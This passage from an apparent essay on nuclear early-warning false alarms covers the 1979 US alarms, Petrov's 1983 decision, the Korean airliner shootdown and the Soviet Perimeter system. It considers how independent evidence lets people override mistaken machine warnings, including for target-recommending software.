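In each American alarm, officers inferred that no attack was under way because other sensors had not detected one. That inference is justified only to the extent that officers can be confident the sensors and links are working. Brown specifically noted in the memo that they were working in November 1979. Without that knowledge, officers would risk an error of omission.

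The strength of the inference also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose working radars would detect a real attack 99% of the time and detect nothing during a false alarm. The table shows the probability of an attack after the radars detect nothing.

| Chance of a real attack before checking | Radars known to be working | 10% chance that the radar link has failed |
|---|---|---|
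| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 84 |

When tensions are low, a radar that detects no missiles is convincing evidence that none are coming, even if the link to it is slightly doubtful. In a crisis, a commander with the same evidence might still see a more than 1% chance that hundreds of missiles are coming. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford professor Scott Sagan similarly argues that officials might have gone further in their response in 1979 or 1980 if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

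Waiting for both sensors to agree could also mean missing a real attack. Missiles from submarines could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early, so the second confirmation might never arrive. Hart and Goldwater report that after officers had identified the June data as false, "there seemed to be an air of confusion" while they looked for the source. The senators ask whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray data.

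From the late 1970s, US war plans included an option to launch missiles while under attack. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought this option weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress. An institution that keeps both kinds of sensor can still lose much of their benefit if its plans leave too little time to consult them.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

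Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre that checked such warnings, concluded that the reports were false. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, bases its account mainly on Petrov's published interviews. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, and nobody has released a record of it comparable to the American memos.

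Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the satellite, a US missile base in Montana and the sun were lined up when the alarm sounded. High clouds could then have reflected enough sunlight to look like a missile's exhaust, though they call this a guess. The explanation fits a change the next year, when the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same bases from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

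Chatham House reports that Petrov first checked other satellites in the same system and that their readings matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation. The satellites took turns watching the United States, so a reflection should have affected only the one in line with the sun. The satellites' computers may have shared a fault, or the account may be wrong on this detail. If the readings did match, several sensors of the same kind supported a false warning.

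Petrov then looked for other kinds of evidence. Poor weather prevented visual confirmation, and he had no supporting radar data. He also found the number of missiles implausibly small, since he expected a real attack to be massive. The system gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think a warning could be that reliable under those conditions. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

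His reasoning about numbers was sensible that night but would be a poor general rule. The American false alarms showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, so an officer who distrusted only small attacks would have believed them. That officer would also dismiss a real launch of five missiles.

Petrov's background probably mattered too. He was an engineer and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Blair, who had met him, thought he had not been conditioned to accept a computer's assessment as final. If so, the safeguard depended partly on chance, because Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night.

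How close the incident came to war is much less certain. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the Soviet General Staff, in which case Petrov was advising his superiors, not deciding whether they would hear of the warnings. They write that he took no action, whereas Chatham House says he reported a false alarm. Chatham House also notes that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch only once under attack, not on a warning alone. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism* reports that Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that one person could not start or prevent a nuclear war, a claim the website disputes. The mission had an interest in making Soviet controls look sound, and Petrov had reason to defend himself because he believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat.

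### A misidentified airliner

Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet air defence had failed to correct a misidentification. On 1 September 1983, a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 strayed into Soviet airspace after an error made while flying on autopilot. Soviet controllers had been tracking a US reconnaissance aircraft, which also had four engines under its wings. According to Chatham House, the two aircraft crossed paths on radar, and the tracking system lost the American plane and picked up the airliner.

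A fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, then followed the aircraft and reported flashing lights. His observation came from a different source than the radar track and might have cast doubt on the identification, but it did not alarm the controllers. They ordered him to fire, and all 269 people on board died.

Like the American officers in 1979, the controllers had a second source of evidence, but theirs was weaker. Direct sensor data contradicted the American warning outright, while flashing lights only made a military aircraft less likely, and controllers who already believed they were following one could explain the lights away. An air-defence procedure could protect the pilot's judgment by asking for a description of the aircraft before the pilot hears what the controllers think it is. It could also specify in advance which observations would stop an attack, so that the pilot's report would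 affect the decision.

The same test is useful for software that recommends targets. Suppose a program selects a building and compiles a file of the images and messages it based the selection on. An officer who sees only that file can notice contradictions in it but can't tell what the program left out. More time would help the officer find contradictions but do little to reveal omissions. A separate analyst who received the location without the program's conclusion could judge the target independently, unless the analyst relied on the same mistaken intelligence.

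The response to a disagreement between human and machine should depend on the setting. An army can often postpone a planned strike until it has better evidence, so requiring the analyst and the program to agree may do little harm. But an air-defence crew that waits for agreement may be hit by the missile it was trying to identify.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

A rule that only people may order the use of nuclear weapons prevents a computer from launching them by itself, but it does not ensure that those people have any evidence except the computer's. Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In November 1979 the officers were in that position because they had both the authority to stop and direct sensor data that let them recognise the mistake.

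The Soviet Perimeter system shows how narrow the human role can become. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few people in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. They could in principle have refused, but with communications cut, they would have had little means of checking whether the conditions were genuine.

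Hart and Goldwater also recommend that the commander who decides whether an attack is under way should not be responsible for the response. They found wide agreement on this, but note that it had received little formal study. A commander who has to get bombers off the ground may require less evidence of an attack because waiting is so dangerous. A separate assessor can report what the sensors show and leave that commander to decide what risk to accept.

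### Learning from alarms when no attack is real

Researchers can't tell from the record of nuclear warnings how well officers distinguish real attacks from false alarms. They would need to know how often officers accept correct warnings as well as wrong ones, but the 147 conferences on possible threats involved many harmless or false warnings and no real attack. Officers may have become very good at telling the difference, or they may just have become very ready to reject warnings. Experiments on pilots and clinicians can show how people respond to conflicting information under pressure, but they can't fill this gap.

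Brown told Carter that he was determined to keep a run of false alarms from leading officers to dismiss a genuine warning. The civilian evidence on habituation makes this worry reasonable, although a missile warning gets far more attention than a routine permission request.

Hospitals can plant errors in daily work, but a convincing simulated attack on live nuclear warning screens would be far too dangerous, as the alarm of November 1979 showed. NORAD responded by building a separate test facility for $16 million. Exercises on separate equipment can show whether officers recognise a realistic attack and follow the sensor checks. But officers who know they are in an exercise may not respond as they would if they believed they had five minutes left.
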